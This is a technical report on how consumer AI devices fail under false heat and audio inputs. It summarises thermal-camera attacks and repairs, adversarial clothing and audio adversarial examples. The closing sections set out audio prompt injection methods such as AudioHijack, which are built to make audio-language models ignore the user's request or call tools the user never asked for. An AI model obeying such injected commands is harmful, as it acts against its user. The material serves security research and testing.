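# Testing consumer AI devices with false sensor and audio inputs: failure modes and fallback behaviour

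## How a device senses, how testers disturb it, and what fallback means

Many household devices now act on sensor data. A phone unlocks when its camera picks up the owner's face, and a smart speaker places an order when its microphones pick up the right words. In both, a trained model turns the data into a decision, either on the device or on a remote server. The general name for this arrangement is embedded AI.

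Testers feed such devices' sensors false or disturbed inputs, such as misplaced heat, a printed face or altered sound. They record how the device fails and whether it falls back to safer behaviour. A third-party assessor is any tester other than the maker, and a perturbation is any deliberate change to what a sensor receives, made to see how the device responds.

The example used here is an imaginary oven with a heat sensor on its front, facing the kitchen. The oven switches off when the sensor registers nobody there. Its model recognises a person in a map of temperatures, so a cook who stands still over a saucepan should still count as present. Similar devices exist. Smithsonian magazine's *Seven Fascinating Inventions Unveiled at the 2026 Consumer Electronics Show* (2026) includes the iGuardStove, a $399 device that shuts off a stove after five minutes without movement. It has no AI and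 responds only to motion. UC Santa Barbara's *FLIR EmberEye Poster* (2024) describes a student prototype that uses infrared and visible-light cameras above the stove to detect both people and cooking.

### From warmth to switch

A modern sensor has four main parts, according to *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Xiao, Zhu and colleagues' 2025 review of security research. A transducer turns a physical stimulus into a weak electrical signal. Conditioning circuits amplify and filter that signal, then convert it to numbers. A communication interface passes the numbers on, and a power supply runs the other parts.

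The oven's transducer would probably be a thermopile array, a grid of small detectors that measure the heat radiating from whatever is in front of them. The fall detector in *TaFall* (2026) uses one about 9 millimetres across that costs $10 and produces a temperature map of 80 by 62 points. An entry-level thermal camera with 320 by 240 points costs around $500. The low-resolution map shows a person's rough posture but no face, which suits a kitchen, but it also gives the model little detail to distinguish a person from something else warm.

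The model reads the map and outputs "person" or "nobody", usually with a confidence score. A rule then turns the output into a decision, such as switching off after several minutes of "nobody", and a relay cuts the power. Robotics engineers call these stages perception, planning and control. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars and point out that each stage relies on the one before it being correct, so an error in perception can lead to a wrong plan and a dangerous action. The oven's chain is much shorter than a car's, but it has the same dependence, because the relay cannot check whether the warm shape was a cook.

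*Sensor Security* (2022) argues that false inputs work because light, heat and sound arrive unencrypted, and a sensor cannot distinguish a legitimate signal from a fake. Heat, for example, carries nothing like a password that software could check.

### Where a perturbation enters

The simplest perturbation is an ordinary physical stimulus in the wrong place. A hot-water bottle on a kitchen chair radiates the kind of heat the sensor is built to measure, so the model may label it a person even when every component works perfectly. *Privacy-Preserved Fall Detection Method with Three-Dimensional Convolutional Neural Network* warns that a non-human heat source whose temperature fluctuates often may be mistaken for a human. It suggests masking that part of the image if the source's position is known in advance. This is awkward for an oven because the obvious area to mask is the hob, where the cook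 leans.

A spoof enters at the same point, but the tester designs it to pass as the real thing. Examples are a photograph held up to a face scanner and, for the oven, a heated dummy. The international ISO/IEC (2023) standard for testing biometric devices against spoofs covers only attacks at the capture device while it is collecting the face or fingerprint. Whether a warm object is a spoof or an accident depends on who put it there and why, and the sensor's output may be identical in both cases. In their survey *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this point about laser-based distance sensors, where a hostile pulse and an accidental reflection can cause the same failure. They argue that the two should be analysed together for machines that act physically, although engineers have traditionally treated the pulse as a security problem and the reflection as a safety problem.

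Interference with the electronics exploits responses the designer never intended. Xiao and colleagues divide these into two classes. In the first, the signal is of the right physical kind but outside the intended range. A microphone is meant for sound between 20 hertz and 20 kilohertz, yet it also responds to ultrasound. Its response to an input *x* is slightly curved, roughly a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², and when two ultrasonic tones arrive together, the squared term creates a new tone at the difference between their frequencies. This effect can make the microphone record speech that nobody in the room heard. In the second class, the signal is of the wrong physical kind. Laser light on a tiny microphone warms the diaphragm, the warming moves it, and the circuit registers the movement as sound. Wires can also pick up radio waves as an antenna does, and *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection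 Attacks and Defenses* (2019) describes attacks that enter through the wiring between a sensor and its processor. In the oven, such interference would change the temperature map without changing the temperature of the kitchen.

Some of these attacks are much more practical than others. Xiao and colleagues report demonstrations at about 20 metres with ultrasound and 25 metres with lasers, while many attacks using radiated radio interference worked only within about ten centimetres. They found no published attack that used heat to disturb a sensor meant to measure something else, because heat is hard to send over a distance and slow to change.

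An adversarial example targets the model. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes it as a modified sample that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. The attacker computes the change, which people may barely notice or not notice at all. A tester could slightly alter a stored temperature map and feed it to the oven's model as a file. Producing the same pattern with real heat in a kitchen is harder, because the change must survive the distance, the coarse grid and the noise filter. Similarly, altering an audio file is easier than making the change work when testers play the sound over the air, meaning through a loudspeaker and into a microphone.

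If the oven has a voice assistant, it may also be vulnerable to audio prompt injection. This is an instruction hidden in sound, perhaps in a video playing in the next room, that the assistant obeys although its user did not give it. The microphone may work properly and the model may transcribe the words correctly, but the assistant mistakes them for a command from its user. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats prompt injection as fundamentally different from attacks on image classifiers, though both manipulate an input.

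### When a fooled sensor does not fool the device

In a light switch that responds directly to brightness, a wrong reading leads to a wrong action. Xiao and colleagues argue that the link is looser in other devices. In one of their examples, a recorded command that reaches a speaker by ultrasound cannot easily pass a check on whose voice it is.

A second sensor also helps, up to a point. If the oven had a camera as well, a hot-water bottle would have to look like a person in both. But rules for combining sensors often give more weight to whichever reading seems most certain at the time. Xiao and colleagues describe self-driving work in which satellite positioning dominated the combined estimate when the other sensors were uncertain, so false positioning signals could then control it. An oven in a dark kitchen would have a similar weakness, because the camera's readings would be uncertain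 and the heat sensor would in effect determine the result alone. Khan and colleagues found that only a few of their 48 studies attacked the combining stage, and they list limited real-world testing among the field's main gaps.

Xu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, distinguish attacks that fool only a robotic vehicle's perception from attacks that also change its final action. Their model yields 103 possible routes for a spoof, of which earlier studies had verified 26. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, map the conditions under which an injected error passes from one module to the next and causes a physical effect. A high failure rate for a sensor or model is therefore fairly weak evidence about the product until somebody has tested the remaining steps between that component and the physical effect.

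### Kinds of failure

A missed detection is a failure to register something that is there. For example, an oven that fails to detect the cook shuts off and spoils the dinner. A phantom detection registers something that is not there. An oven that detects a cook in an empty room stays on with nobody watching it.

Missed detections can occur without a tester causing them. People stand out less to an infrared sensor against a warm background, and *Monitoring Indoor People Presence in Buildings Using Low-Cost Infrared Sensor Array* reports that average accuracy fell to 95% with varied walking speeds and room temperatures of up to 30 °C. A kitchen with the oven on can get that warm. Phantom detections have been studied less in some settings where they matter. *Child Presence Detection Algorithm in School Buses Based on Infrared Array* reports 40 trials, each with a child aboard, and leaves hot-water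 bottles, warm electronics, sun-heated seats and pets for further study.

Either error can also be a silent failure, which is a wrong output with no warning and no fallback. The phantom cook is the worrying case because the oven stays on and appears to be working normally. The opposite fault is a false trip, a fallback set off by a genuine input. For example, a cook in a thick coat might produce a faint, patchy heat image, and the oven shuts down because the model's confidence is too low, even though someone is there. If this happens too often, the owner will look for a way to disable the feature.

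Testers often summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the device or model does what the tester intended. The rate means little unless readers also know the tester's aim. For example, a tester trying to keep an oven on and one trying to turn it off would count opposite outcomes as successes, and only keeping it on creates a fire risk.

### Kinds of fallback

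Fallback is what a device does when it cannot rely on its input. It may prompt the user again, as when an oven beeps and waits for someone to press a button. It may require a stronger check, as when a phone rejects a face and asks for the passcode. It can also limit its functions (the oven drops to a low temperature), stop altogether, or alert a person, perhaps by messaging a relative.

The right fallback depends on the action involved and can differ within a single product line. A copy of the iGuardStove manual on ManualsHive describes reminders before the stove shuts off. When the cook returns, the electric model resumes by itself, but the gas model stays off until someone presses a button, presumably because gas flowing again without a flame is dangerous. Another device, covered in SecurityInfoWatch's *CES Tech* (2026), cuts power to the stove when it detects the sound of a smoke alarm.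 Stopping is an easy choice there because a false alarm does little harm. But a robot that clings to a window by suction could fall if it switched off.

A fallback needs a trigger, such as a drop in the model's confidence, a disagreement between two sensors, or a reading that differs from what the device's own actions should have produced. If the oven has been heating for ten minutes and the map shows no change near its door, something is wrong with the sensor. Blocking a sensor tends to leave such signs, and Xu and colleagues leave jamming out of their review partly because it is generally easy to detect. A good spoof leaves fewer signs. The warm dummy produces a steady, plausible reading that the model accepts with high confidence, so a fallback that waits for low confidence may never start. Feng and colleagues propose judging recovery directly, by how often a fallback routine succeeds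 after a deliberate fault and how long it takes.

### Who tests, and with what access

NIST calls a test white-box when the tester has full knowledge of the system, including the model's design and training data. In a black-box test, the tester has little or no such knowledge and works through the interfaces open to any user. Grey-box tests fall in between. White-box tests show how badly a system could fail against a fully informed attacker, while black-box tests are closer to what a stranger could do.

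University groups have full access to models whose internals are public and almost none to products bought in a shop. A consumer organisation usually buys the product at retail and judges it from outside. A maker may hire a security firm and give it documents, or the firm may start uninvited with a retail unit. A certification body normally works with samples and paperwork that the maker supplies. Even an outsider with no documents can buy a second unit and study it first, and Xiao and colleagues say most sensor studies assume this. Such a tester often has to infer whether a false input worked from an indicator light or from what the device does next.

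Testing with false inputs differs from the maker's own sensor testing, which mostly checks accuracy with the signals the sensor is meant to receive. It also differs from a network penetration test, in which the tester looks for a way into the device's software, accounts or wireless links.

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) used an AI security agent to test three consumer robots: a robotic lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton for walking and a window-cleaning robot. They gave the agent the product names but no technical documents, and human operators supervised and guided its work. In about seven hours, the team listed 38 vulnerabilities, 9 in the lawnmower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner, and rated 30 of them critical or high. The vulnerabilities include shared passwords, unencrypted data, Bluetooth links that accept commands from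 anyone in range, and firmware updates without a signature check. The team warns that someone nearby could switch off the window cleaner's suction while it hangs on the glass.

The total should be read with some caution. Two of the exoskeleton flaws were found by reading the app's code and were not demonstrated in practice, one finding on the window cleaner's cloud service appeared only once, and two entries concern privacy compliance. Several of the researchers also work for Alias Robotics, which develops the AI agent. Still, most of the listed faults are serious and rather basic. The exoskeleton's maker replied that it was not accepting vulnerability reports.

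None of the 38 involves a false input to a sensor. The lawnmower has a camera, a laser scanner and satellite positioning, but the study has no results on how it behaves when one of them is wrong. A penetration tester might find a way to switch the oven on from the street, and a proper login would fix that, but it would not fix the problem with the hot-water bottle.

### What each kind of evidence can show

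An experiment on a single sensor or model can show that a weakness exists and how it works, but not whether any product would act on the wrong reading. A trial on a retail product covers the whole chain from stimulus to action, though only for that unit, software version and room. Laboratories that repeat one procedure across many products can compare them fairly on the inputs it includes. Fallback tests show what happens after an input goes bad, which accuracy figures do not measure. Records from devices in use can reveal failures that no tester thought of, but they seldom include how often the device worked, so they are a poor guide to failure rates. Certification based on documents can confirm that a manufacturer has declared or documented what a rule requires, but only a test or a record of use can show whether the device behaves that way in someone's home.

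## Experiments on heat sensors: false and hidden thermal signatures

The imaginary oven measures heat with a small, coarse array. Most published experiments with false heat use a finer sensor, the thermal camera that car and drone makers install for night vision. *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, February 2026) probably reports the most detailed of these experiments. The weaknesses it describes are in how the camera forms and processes its picture, before any detection model receives it.

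### How a thermal camera makes an image

Thermal cameras typically record infrared light with wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres, which people and warm objects give off even in darkness. Ordinary glass blocks this light, so the lenses are usually germanium or zinc selenide. The lens focuses the light onto a bolometer array, a grid of tiny detectors whose electrical resistance changes as they warm up. The camera converts each detector's resistance into one pixel.

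The detectors also respond to the temperature of the camera itself. *Thermal Image Processing via Physics-Inspired Deep Networks* (2021) explains that most low-cost cameras do not hold the detectors at a steady temperature, so their readings drift slowly and unevenly. A wall at a uniform temperature can then look blotchy. Measuring a known heat source in advance helps, but *Estimating temperatures with low-cost infrared cameras using deep neural networks* (2023) notes that the corrections are valid only for the individual camera that collected the data.

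The camera therefore has to correct itself while it runs, usually every two to five minutes. Some cameras briefly close an internal shutter and use its even surface as a reference. That interrupts the picture, which is a problem in a moving car, so automotive cameras tend to estimate the drift by averaging many frames of the scene. This relies on the car's movement to change the scenery, so that whatever stays fixed in the picture is probably drift.

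The last step, equalization, converts each raw thermal pixel from 14 or 16 bits (16,384 or 65,536 possible values) to the format the detection model receives, usually 8 bits (256 shades of grey). The simplest method, linear scaling, makes the coldest point black and the hottest white, and shades everything else in proportion. It works badly when most of the scene lies within a few degrees, because many shades then go to temperatures that hardly any pixel has.

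Plateau equalization, a common method in automotive cameras, is designed to keep a large, even patch of road or sky from taking up most of the grey shades in the image. It counts how many pixels have each value, caps the highest counts at a set limit, and spreads the excess over the other values. This makes a pedestrian stand out more clearly.

### A hot object that hides a person

The first flaw that Bhupathiraju and colleagues describe arises when no peak in the count reaches the limit. There is then nothing to cut off, and they found that the camera behaves much as if it were scaling linearly. In linear scaling, a pixel with raw value I gets the grey level

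g = 255 × (I − I_min) / (I_max − I_min)

where I_min and I_max are the lowest and highest values anywhere in the picture. A single very hot object raises I_max, and everything else gets darker and flatter.

For example, suppose the temperatures in a street at night range from 10 °C to 40 °C, and a person with a surface temperature of 34 °C stands in front of a wall at 20 °C. The scene spans 30 °C and the person is 14 °C warmer than the wall, so they are 119 grey levels apart (14/30 × 255). If an object at 200 °C comes into view, the span grows to 190 °C and the same 14 °C difference covers only 19 levels. The person is then at level 32 and the wall at level 13, both close to black. Each grey level also represents about 0.75 °C instead of 0.12 °C, so the smaller differences that mark out an arm or a face largely disappear.

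The example gives an 84% loss of contrast, but it treats raw values as proportional to temperature, which is only roughly true. In bench tests, the team measured a 91% drop in the pedestrian's brightness with the heat source close to the camera and a 50% drop with it 20 metres away. A linear formula with an extra factor of 0.83 fitted these results. The drop was the same wherever the pedestrian stood, as expected from the formula, which has no term for the pedestrian's position.

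The team checked three public collections of thermal images against a limit in the middle of the usual range, and 19%, 35% and 61% of the images stayed below it. In scenes like those, any sufficiently hot object could flatten the image's contrast, even without an attacker.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested three cameras. In their conference slides, they associate the FLIR Boson with cars, the InfiRay T2S with robots and the FPV XK-C130 with drones. They ran the images through three widely used detection models, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN, and through two fusion models, which combine a thermal image with an ordinary colour one. In some tests, they added the effect of a heat source to street scenes from a public FLIR dataset. They ran others outdoors with a real heat source and a real pedestrian.

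On the stored scenes, the study measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a model finds real objects and falls when it reports false ones. A detection counts as correct if the overlap between the model's box and the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. The study's summary gives a drop of 50% for pedestrians and 45% for the fusion models, but the detailed results vary more, and several are worse. Pedestrian scores fell from 0.35 for YOLOv5, 0.30 for YOLOv8 and 0.73 for Faster R-CNN to below 0.1, a loss of more than two-thirds in each case. The two YOLO models were already rather poor at finding pedestrians in this dataset before the heat source appeared.

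The fusion models started at 0.94 or higher. One of them, a version of Faster R-CNN that merges the two images pixel by pixel, lost 0.80 points. The other, DAMSDet, which extracts features from each image separately and then chooses among them, lost 0.31. The team had left the colour images of the same street unaltered, but these did not make up for the damaged thermal images. In both models, detection of cars was less affected than detection of people.

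Changing the equalization method may not help much. With two alternatives to plateau equalization, the three detectors still missed between 66% and 87% of pedestrians. Training might help a little. YOLOv8's performance declined more gradually than that of the other two detectors as the source got hotter, and the team suspects this is because its original training included images with varied brightness and contrast.

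Outdoors, all three detectors found a crossing pedestrian at least 96% of the time with no heat source present. With the source switched on, they missed the pedestrian in every frame from the T2S and Boson cameras, at night and in daylight. They did better with the XK-C130, but detected the pedestrian at most 46% of the time at night. That camera's proprietary form of equalization may explain the difference. The team then drove a car at 40 km/h towards a pedestrian standing beside the heat source. The detectors missed the pedestrian in all frames from the Boson, 93% to 100% from the T2S and 43% to 78% from the XK-C130.

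These high rates are shares of frames, and the study does not report how many separate drives they came from. The drive at 40 km/h began 50 metres from the pedestrian, so it lasted about four and a half seconds. The T2S records roughly 25 frames a second, so one run yields a little over 100 similar frames, and a score of 100% could come from very few runs. For the night-time crossing, the team also set the Boson to scale linearly, to imitate a scene with widely varied temperatures. The result therefore shows what happens once the flaw is active, but it does not show how often the flaw would be active on an ordinary road.

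### A phantom that outlasts its source

The second flaw is in the correction for drift. The camera keeps a running estimate for each pixel and updates it with each new image:

new estimate = ω × new image + (1 − ω) × old estimate

The weight ω was about 0.2 for the T2S, so an old estimate keeps 80% of its influence after one update, 64% after two and about 0.1% after 31. In the team's model, those 31 updates take about 31 seconds. The XK-C130 took 41 seconds to settle to the same degree, and the Boson took 2 minutes and 48 seconds.

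If a hot object stays in one part of the view while the camera is correcting itself, the camera counts the object's heat as drift and subtracts too much there. It keeps subtracting afterwards, so a dark patch in the object's shape remains until the next correction. The patch can even grow stronger for a while after the object leaves. Direct sunlight or the exhaust of a motorcycle waiting at a traffic light could leave a mark in the same way, though presumably not one that looks like a person.

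The detectors identified the team's heat source as a pedestrian when it had a human outline. The attack success rate (here, the share of images in which the model detected the phantom) reached 91% for YOLOv8, 94% for YOLOv5 and 100% for Faster R-CNN in tests on 3,749 stored images. It reached 56% and 70% for the fusion models. A figure in a crossing pose, with clearly visible limbs, worked better than the other figures.

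The models mistake a patch colder than its surroundings for a person, so they seem to rely more on outline than on warmth. A rule that people must be warmer than the background would reject this false detection on a cool night, but it would also reject real pedestrians on hot afternoons when the wall behind them is warmer than they are.

The phantom was fairly robust outdoors. With a stationary camera at night, the success rate reached 100% for the T2S and XK-C130 and 90% for the Boson, on which the patch took about two minutes to develop fully. The Boson's rate dropped to 73% by day because a warm background makes it harder to create enough contrast. The team then exposed the cameras to the source and drove a car over a 500-metre stretch at 40 km/h. The table shows those results alongside the ones for the hidden pedestrian.

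| Camera | Frames with the real pedestrian missed, 40 km/h | Frames with a phantom pedestrian, 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR Boson | 100% | at least 55.1% |
| InfiRay T2S | 93–100% | at least 91.8% |
| FPV XK-C130 | 43–78% | at least 83.6% |

No camera was best at both resisting phantoms and detecting real pedestrians. The Boson was the most resistant to phantoms but missed the real pedestrian every time, while the XK-C130 missed pedestrians least often but had a high rate of phantoms.

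The delay makes such a failure harder to investigate. By the time the phantom appears, the object that caused it may be several streets behind, and nothing in the surroundings explains the detection. Slides by Bhupathiraju and colleagues include phantoms that a detector labelled as a person with confidence scores of 0.76 and 0.85, so checking for low confidence would probably not have revealed them.

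### A reflection with a human shape

The third flaw is ghosting, in which some of the light from a bright source bounces between the lens surfaces and produces a faint second image. In a colour camera, this ghost takes the shape of the lens opening, usually a polygon. Thermal cameras have round openings and lenses that scatter little infrared light, so the ghost keeps the shape of the hot object that caused it and appears upside down on the opposite side of the picture. If the optical centre is at (x₀, y₀) and the hot object is at (x, y), the ghost is at (2x₀ − x, 2y₀ − y).

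On stored images this looked like the most serious flaw of the three. The detectors all reported a person in more than 99% of images at best, while the rates for the fusion models were 98% and 91%. DAMSDet did better than the other fusion model with the hidden pedestrian but worse here. It favours the thermal image because a colour camera may have failed in the dark, so a bright thermal ghost can mislead it.

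The outdoor results were much weaker. Only the Boson produced ghosts strong enough to cause a detection, and the small heat source had to be within a metre or two of the camera. The vehicle moved at just 2.5 km/h for safety. Faster R-CNN reported a person in 76% of the frames, YOLOv5 in 28% and YOLOv8 in 24%. The team expects a larger source to work from further away, although it would still have to move to keep the reflection in place. The fall from 99% on stored images to about a quarter of frames at low speed is a good reason not to rely on stored-image scores alone.

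Bhupathiraju and colleagues warn that repairing one flaw by itself can make another worse. Linear scaling dims ghosts along with everything else, so a camera that equalizes well enough to keep a pedestrian visible will tend to show stronger ghosts.

### Three repairs and what they cost

The team therefore proposes three changes to the camera's processing that are meant to work together. The first is to equalization. A very hot object produces a sharp spike in the count of pixel values, and the revised method finds such spikes and leaves them out before it assigns the shades of grey. In the worked example, the 200 °C object would become white, and the rest of the street would get most of the 256 shades back.

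Bhupathiraju and colleagues state that this cuts the drop in mean average precision from 50% to 4%. However, the detailed evidence for the 4% seems to be a detection rate in one outdoor scene, while the 50% is a loss of precision across a dataset. The researchers filmed a stationary pedestrian beside the heat source at four distances, with 100 frames at each, and ran one detector, Faster R-CNN. It found the person in 96.3% of frames at 20 metres, 98.1% at 15 metres and all frames at 10 and 5 metres, which is an excellent recovery from missing the person altogether.

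They also applied the method to 565 ordinary street images containing harmless heat sources such as sunlight. The processed images scored 0.96 on a similarity index where 1 means identical, so the method does little visible damage. The index does not measure whether the detectors performed equally well on them.

The second repair limits the correction for drift. The camera counts the consecutive frames in which a pixel's estimate rises, and once the count passes a threshold, it stops updating that pixel until the estimate falls again. This removed the phantom in the reported test. A real person standing still could trigger the same rule, so the team had a pedestrian stand in front of the camera for five minutes. Updates paused for only 3.6 seconds in total, because even a person trying to stand still moves slightly, and the detector's confidence stayed at 92%.

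A paused pixel receives no correction, so real drift may continue during the pause. The threshold also has to suit each camera, and the team derived its values from the exposures that had worked in its own experiments. The team reports no test in which someone who knew the rule tried to get around it.

The third repair relies on the ghost appearing opposite its source in the picture. When the camera detects something hot enough to cause a ghost, it darkens the corresponding area on the opposite side. This suppressed all the ghosts in the outdoor test. People are too cool to trigger the darkening, but if a pedestrian appeared exactly opposite a hot exhaust pipe in the picture, the camera would darken the pedestrian. The reported tests do not cover that case, which seems important for a device meant to prevent collisions.

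The alternatives also have drawbacks. A hood around the lens reduces ghosts but narrows the view. Laser-based distance sensors could check whether an obstacle is really there, but they lose range and accuracy in fog and rain, when thermal cameras are most useful. Radar works better in bad weather but gives a much coarser picture.

Owners cannot install any of the three repairs, because the processing is inside the camera and belongs to the manufacturer. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research group, says in the University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked* that "everything that we discovered is internal to the sensor." The team informed the manufacturers, but Rampazzi does not expect to hear whether they change anything.

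Even a perfect repair would not stop the simplest deception, such as a warm dummy. Aaryan and Zhou (2026) point out in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?*, a survey of heat-related attacks on vehicles, that the defences address processing errors and that an object with a physically plausible heat pattern can still pass. They recommend comparing the heat image with data from other sensors while allowing for how reliable each sensor is at the time, since a colour camera may not show a person at night. They also recommend counting missed real hazards along with rejected spoofs, which is sensible because a camera could block every spoof by ignoring most warm objects.

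The survey repeats the figures from *The Heat is On* without reproducing the physical tests. The original team has published its images, models and scripts, so others can rerun the detectors on the same recordings. Neither work shows whether a complete vehicle would have braked for the phantom or hit the pedestrian, because the outdoor tests recorded only the detection models' output.

### Clothing and boards that hide their wearer

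Before this work, most research on fooling thermal imaging targeted the detection model rather than the camera's processing. It used real warm and cool patches as adversarial examples, which keep the model from detecting the person carrying them.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, started this line of research with a board of small light bulbs that a person holds in front of the body. They recorded 20 short videos and compared 1,853 frames each with the bulb board, a blank board of the same size and no board. The detector's average precision, the score for a single type of object, fell by 34.48% with the bulbs and by 14.91% with the blank board, which only covers part of a warm body. Somewhat more than half of the effect therefore came from the pattern of bulbs. Not every later study includes a blank board, although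 it is a valuable control.

Later versions are easier to wear. Wei, Wang and colleagues used warming and cooling pastes in *HOTCOLD Block* (2022). In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images Based on 3D Modeling* (2026), Zhu, Huang and colleagues hid insulating patches inside clothes that look ordinary to the eye. These clothes had an attack success rate of 80.11% indoors and 76.85% outdoors against the detector YOLOv9. The rates were only 26.53% and 23.03% when the patches were placed at random, so the computed arrangement matters.

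*AdvDisplay* (Li, Wan and colleagues, AAAI 2025) describes a display that can change its pattern. It consists of thermoelectric coolers, small plates that heat up or cool down depending on the direction of the current. In simulation, the display reduced a detector's average precision from 100% to 41.2%, while a random pattern on the same display reduced it only to 87.2%. The starting score was 100% because the test used only images in which the detector already found the person. In a physical test at two metres, the display hid the volunteer in 96.1% of cases.

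At five metres the rate was about 42%, because the camera's resolution of 160 by 120 pixels blurred the pattern. The baseline in the physical test was a volunteer who held nothing, so some of the success may have come from the board covering the body, as in the 2021 study. Retraining the detector on examples of the patterns helped only partly, lowering the simulated success rate from 48.2% to 29.7%. The newest device, described in *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), is a military camouflage patch that electrically changes its heat emission to match the background.

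In a household, these patterns matter mainly where somebody wants to avoid detection, such as a burglar passing a thermal security camera, and less for appliances such as ovens, whose users have no reason to hide. Fine patterns would probably also work less well on the very coarse sensors that suit home appliances. The 80-by-62-point array described earlier has roughly a quarter as many pixels as the camera that blurred the thermoelectric display at five metres.

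### What this means for sensors in the home

None of these experiments tested decisions made by a finished product. *The Heat is On* used cameras that are components for vehicles and drones, and research detectors that the team trained itself. The thermoelectric display experiment came slightly closer to testing a consumer product, because the testers filmed the display with a FLIR ONE Pro, a thermal camera that plugs into a phone, but they then ran the recordings through their own detector.

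The delayed phantom seems less likely to carry over to an oven. Bhupathiraju and colleagues note that fixed cameras more often correct drift with a shutter, which would probably prevent it. Linear scaling is a more plausible risk, because in everyday cooking a hot pan can be the 200 °C object, with no attacker involved. An oven that compressed its temperature map into 256 linear steps could stop detecting the cook when the pan got hot. One that passed the temperatures directly to its model would avoid this problem.

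Many existing presence sensors are passive infrared sensors, the kind in most motion-activated lights. These compare the heat falling on two neighbouring elements and produce a signal when a warm object moves from one element's field of view to the other's. Texas Instruments' *Occupancy Detection Using Passive Infrared-Based Technology* (2023) explains that a stationary object produces no detectable response. The sensor will therefore miss a cook who stands still over a saucepan, even when it is working correctly.

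The US Department of Energy (DOE, 2022) put two commercial home motion sensors through up to 4,000 hours of accelerated stress to study wear and reliability, but did not test them with false heat. Security researchers have used false heat to trigger the motion sensors in wireless home security cameras from a distance, so household equipment could register phantom detections. However, these simpler sensors respond to a change in heat and do not recognise a person in a heat image.

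No published test appears to have used false or hidden thermal signatures on household appliances that recognise people by their heat with a trained model. A basic test would not be difficult to design. A tester could place ordinary warm objects in an empty kitchen, then have a person stand still beside a hot pan, and record over many trials whether the appliance stays on, switches off or asks for confirmation.

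## Experiments on audio models: altered sound fed in as a file

Sound is easier to falsify than heat because many voice systems accept recordings. A tester can alter a recording on a computer and submit the file, so the model receives exactly the altered sound.

### How a tester computes the sound

Digital sound is a list of numbers, typically 16,000 for each second of speech. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, looked for small changes to that list that would make a speech recogniser write a phrase of their choice. Their objective was to

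minimise c × ℓ(x + δ, t) + ‖δ‖²

Here x is the original recording, δ is the change and t is the phrase the tester wants the model to output. The loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to t, so it falls from 13.8 to about 0.1 as the probability rises from one in a million to 90%. The second term penalises audibility by summing the squares of all the changes, so one loud click adds more to it than many tiny adjustments. The constant c sets how much success matters relative to quietness. Carlini and Wagner also capped the loudness of δ and kept lowering the cap until the search failed.

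The search uses the gradient, which shows whether slightly increasing each number in the recording would raise or lower the total. A program adjusts all the numbers a little in the helpful direction, recalculates and repeats. A four-second clip has 64,000 numbers, so tiny changes to each can add up to a different transcript. Computing the gradient means working backwards through the model, so this is a white-box test.

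Carlini and Wagner altered 100 recordings so that Mozilla's version of the speech recogniser DeepSpeech would transcribe them as wrong phrases of their choosing. They tried ten phrases per recording and succeeded every time. On average, the change's peak amplitude was about 3% of the recording's, or 31 decibels lower, which is roughly the difference between background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. They could also make the recogniser transcribe classical music as speech, which took a louder change, or transcribe speech as nothing.

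A refined version of the loss brought the average down to 38 decibels below the recording, but it worked reliably with only one method of turning the network's letter probabilities into text. With a more thorough method, the transcript often moved closer to the chosen phrase without matching it. The neural network was the same in both cases, so changing only the last processing step could prevent a match.

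### From transcripts to actions

A speech recogniser can only write the wrong words, and any harm depends on another program acting on them. An audio-language model takes in a recording and the user's request, then composes an answer. Some of these models can also call tools by outputting a short structured request for other software to do something, such as search the web or send an email. The tester's chosen output t can therefore be a request for an action.

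Many voice assistants still work in two stages, with a recogniser that transcribes the speech and a language model that processes the text. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) contrasts this design with four production systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba that process the sound directly. Direct processing keeps the speaker's tone of voice, which a transcript loses, but a transcript makes it easy for software to check the words that reach the language model.

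Audio-language models are harder to attack than recognisers in one respect, because a recogniser always does the same job, while an audio-language model's answer depends on what the user asks. Someone who tampers with a podcast cannot know whether a listener will ask for a summary, a translation or the name of the guest. Audio prompt injection differs in this way from a jailbreak, in which the attacker is the user and controls the entire input.

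The same sound can disrupt a model's response to many different inputs. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) reports that a single audio segment could silence a model or make it ignore the written instruction and do a different task, with success rates above 95%. Some segments worked only when the speaker was of a certain gender or spoke a certain language, so a tester who used only one voice could miss the failure.

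### AudioHijack

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, studied the outsider's problem in most detail. Their method, AudioHijack, assumes an attacker who knows the model's parameters and can alter a recording, but can neither see nor change the user's request. The objective has three terms:

total = L_adv + α × L_pen + β × L_att

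L_adv is the model's error against the chosen response, as before, but averaged over many user requests. L_pen penalises audibility. L_att is a new term based on attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the next word. It adds a penalty whenever the altered audio receives less than a set share of the attention, so the search favours sounds that draw the model's attention away from the user's request. The constants α and β balance the three terms.

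Computing the sounds over many requests mattered more than the attention term. In a comparison on one model, Mistral's Voxtral-Mini, sounds computed for a single request succeeded on new requests only 18% to 65% of the time, depending on the misbehaviour, while those computed over many requests stayed above 77%. The attention term added 11 to 33 percentage points to the success rate of single-request sounds, but only 1 to 14 points for sounds computed over many requests.

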